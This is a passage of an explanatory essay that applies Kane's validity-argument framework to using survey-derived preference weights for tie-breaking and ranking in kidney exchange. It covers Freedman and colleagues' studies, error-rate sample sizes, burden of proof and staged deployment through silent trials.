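1. **Scoring** goes from what someone did in the test to a score.
2. **Generalisation** goes from that score to how the person would do on the full range of such tasks.
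3. **Extrapolation** goes from the test setting to real life.
4. **Decision** goes from real-life performance to what someone should do about it.

A study of surgeons shows why the last link needs its own evidence. In *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* (2026), independent raters scored how well surgeons set up a working surgical robot, using a checklist based on the views of more than 50 experts. The evidence supported using the scores to help trainees improve, but not yet to accredit surgeons.

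*The interpretation-use argument* mentions that some critics find Kane's approach too flexible to be practical. The approach becomes more specific when applied to a particular use.

### Breaking ties

The tie-breaking proposal by Freedman and colleagues comes from surveys they ran in 2016 and 2017. When several plans for swapping donors produce the same number of transplants, the standard software picks one according to details of how it searches, while the proposed version picks the plan whose patients have the highest total score.

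For scoring, a hospital has to assume that most people would prefer the patient with the higher score. The exact scores hardly matter when they are used to break ties. When Freedman and colleagues replaced them with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the simulated exchange matched each type of patient about as often as before. The assumption would be well supported if different ways of fitting the model and repeated surveys of the same people gave the same order, but a reversal in that order would defeat it.

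Freedman and colleagues fit the scores in two ways, and the two sets of printed scores seem to rank patients differently. The second method multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor for each disadvantage. The factors for heavy drinking and past cancer are 0.132 and 0.291, so a 30-year-old with both should score 0.038. The paper's table gives that score to a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks, and gives the 30-year-old 0.089. The scores appear to be in the wrong rows, and once they are rearranged, both methods rank the patients in the same order. The simulations used the other set of scores, so the error did not affect them. But a hospital that copied the printed figures into its software would give some patients the wrong priority.

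Generalisation assumes that the order also holds for other participants and for patients who fall between the types in the survey. All 289 participants were asked about every pair of the eight types, but real patients may be 45 or 58 and may drink only at weekends. A new survey with a representative sample and more ages could support the assumption. If that sample put healthy 70-year-olds ahead of 30-year-old heavy drinkers, the hospital could no longer say that the old weights gave the public's order.

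Extrapolation would require that people make the same choices about real patients when properly informed. Freedman and colleagues think that whoever sets the priorities should be able to ask experts, for instance about the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. If participants still counted the cancer against a patient after a doctor explained the outlook, that would support the model's weight on it, but if they stopped, the weight would rest on a misunderstanding.

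The decision link holds only if the ties are real and following the majority's preference is better than drawing lots. Two plans with the same number of transplants may not be medically equal, because one may include a patient who cannot wait. A hospital would need to check for such cases, justify each weight, and show through simulations that no group loses nearly every tie. It would have a strong reason to draw lots instead if most people chose a coin flip when offered one, as they did in an earlier study when two patients differed by one drink a week.

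The simulations also show that breaking ties can matter a great deal to patients. About 62% of patients were matched with or without the weights, but with the weights, the exchange matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest. Most of the difference fell on patients who were already hard to match, such as those with type O blood. A fixed ranking has this effect because the same people keep losing. A patient in six ties would have a 1 in 64 chance of losing them all if a coin decided each one, but would be certain to lose them all if the model ranked her below each rival.

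As a remedy, Freedman (2020) proposed in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* that the program draw new weights whenever a patient and donor join, from a distribution that reflects how participants differed. A patient whom only a minority favours can then sometimes come first. In simulations, the matched patients ranked higher, on average, in the orderings drawn this way, and the exchange could match as many people. The higher ranking was almost guaranteed because the program used the same drawn weights to choose its plans. Nobody asked patients or the public whether they would consider the draws fair.

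### Ranking the whole waiting list

The same links require much more when the model ranks everyone:

| Link | Assumption | Supporting evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The weights show how much each consideration counts | Models of different forms produce nearly the same list | Models that fit equally well put different patients at the top |
| Generalisation | The answers hold for every kind of patient, and for other people and times | Accurate predictions for groups held back from fitting, and for a new representative sample | Predictions fail for children, say, or the weights shift within a year |
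| Extrapolation | Informed people would rank real patients as they ranked short descriptions | A panel with full medical records arrives at a similar order | Participants reject the list that their own answers produced |
| Decision | The public's ranking has authority and works better than the present system | An accountable public body adopts it, and it does better in a trial | Some group hardly ever gets a kidney, for reasons nobody can defend |

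Evidence for tie-breaking does not carry over, even for scoring. The finding that the exact scores hardly matter is a good example. Suppose a hospital adds 0.1 points to a patient's score for each year of waiting. In the original scores, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks has 1.000 and the same patient with past skin cancer has 0.236. The second patient would have to wait more than seven and a half years longer to catch up:

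(1.000 − 0.236) ÷ 0.1 = 7.64 years

The evenly spaced scores give these patients 1.000 and 0.999, so about four days would be enough. The two sets of scores break ties in almost the same way but produce completely different waiting lists.

### How much evidence is enough?

The amount of evidence a hospital needs depends on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how likely someone is to catch it in time. Surgeons can't take a kidney back and give it to another patient. A patient who loses a tie-break may get the next kidney, but one who ranks low for years may become too ill for a transplant.

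Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that the model makes grave errors in fewer than 1 case in 1,000. An example of a grave error would be passing over a patient who urgently needs the kidney in favour of one who could safely wait. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no grave errors in *n* independent cases would be 0.999ⁿ. The hospital needs enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%:

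n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

So it needs about 3,000 cases without a single grave error. If it finds one, it needs about 4,740 cases in total.

The cases also have to be independent and relevant. A model will make the same mistake on a hundred near-copies of a case, so the hospital learns little more from them than from one. It learns almost nothing from easy cases about how the model handles contested ones. If 2% of the cases concern children, a set of 3,000 includes only 60 such cases. Even if the model makes no grave errors on those 60, its rate of grave errors for children could be as high as 5%.

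If a person reviews each decision, the model itself can be less reliable. The table shows what the hospital would need in order to keep grave errors below 1 in 1,000 after review:

| Share of grave errors that reviewers catch | Highest acceptable error rate for the model | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 50% | 1 in 500 | About 1,500 |
| None, as in binding use without review | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |

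Hospitals should measure how many errors reviewers catch, for example by including deliberate mistakes in practice cases. A doctor who has agreed with the model 200 times in a row may have stopped checking.

When two patients are medically equal, choosing either one is not a serious error. To use the model for tie-breaking, the hospital mainly has to show that the ties are real and that the same people don't always lose them.

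### Who should have to prove what?

A fixed limit on errors can also block an improvement. If the present procedure makes 4 grave errors in 1,000 cases and the model makes 2, the model would halve the number of grave errors but still fail the 1-in-1,000 test. Messick recommends weighing a proposed use of a test against its alternatives, so a hospital should compare the model with its present procedure. This comparison is fairer but still requires a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4 and 2 errors in 1,000, the hospital would need about 11,700 decisions under each procedure.

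There are good reasons to make the deployer supply the evidence. The deployer chooses to change how patients are treated, usually controls the data and may profit from the change. Patients can't inspect the model, and usually nobody has asked for their consent. If a company keeps the model secret, the hospital may not be able to inspect it either. According to NCME, the issues considered for the 2014 Standards included the tension between proprietary algorithms and users' need to evaluate them.

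The main objection is that the present procedure may never have met this standard either. Freedman and colleagues describe the weights in real kidney exchanges as often opaque and set ad hoc by committees. If only new methods need evidence, a bad old one can survive because nobody has tested it. Delay also harms patients if the model is better than the present procedure, and a hospital with 150 transplants a year would need 20 years to collect 3,000 cases.

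These are good reasons for hospitals to pool their cases and test the present procedure in the same study. They are weaker reasons for using a model without testing it, because a faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that adopts it, whereas different doctors tend to make different mistakes. It therefore seems right to require the deployer to show that the model is better than what it would replace. If the model would be used to break ties, the deployer should also have to show that it is better than a lottery, which is cheap, easy to explain and fair to people with equal claims.

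### Introducing a model in stages

A hospital can collect much of this evidence before the model affects anyone. In a silent trial, the model runs on real cases while the present procedure decides, and the staff who treat patients can't see the model's choices. Suppose the two agree in 850 of 1,000 cases. A panel can then review the other 150 without knowing which choice came from the model. If it prefers the model's choice in 90 and the present procedure's in 60, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The panel should also review some of the 850, since both methods might make the same mistake.

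A silent trial can't show how doctors would react to the model, so the next stage is advisory use. Doctors record their own choice before they see the model's, and the hospital can then check whether the decisions doctors changed were better than their first choices. If doctors follow the model's advice in practice cases where that advice is deliberately wrong, their review is too weak to rely on.

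The hospital could begin by making the model's choices binding only for confirmed ties in one region, for a fixed period and with a right of appeal. Ties also allow a fair experiment, because the hospital could use the model to break a random half of them and a lottery to break the rest. It could then compare who got kidneys, who kept losing and how many appeals succeeded. Even if the results were good, the hospital would have to start again with a silent trial before using the model to rank the whole waiting list.

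Before each stage, the hospital should write down what would make it stop and who has the authority to make that decision. One confirmed grave error might be enough to suspend the model until someone explains the error. Other reasons to stop could include an unexpected fall in one group's transplant rate, a change in how staff record dependents, or a new survey that reverses a ranking the model relies on. Staff also need to stay in practice with the old procedure so that they can return to it. Permission to use the model could expire after two years, so the hospital would have to justify keeping it.
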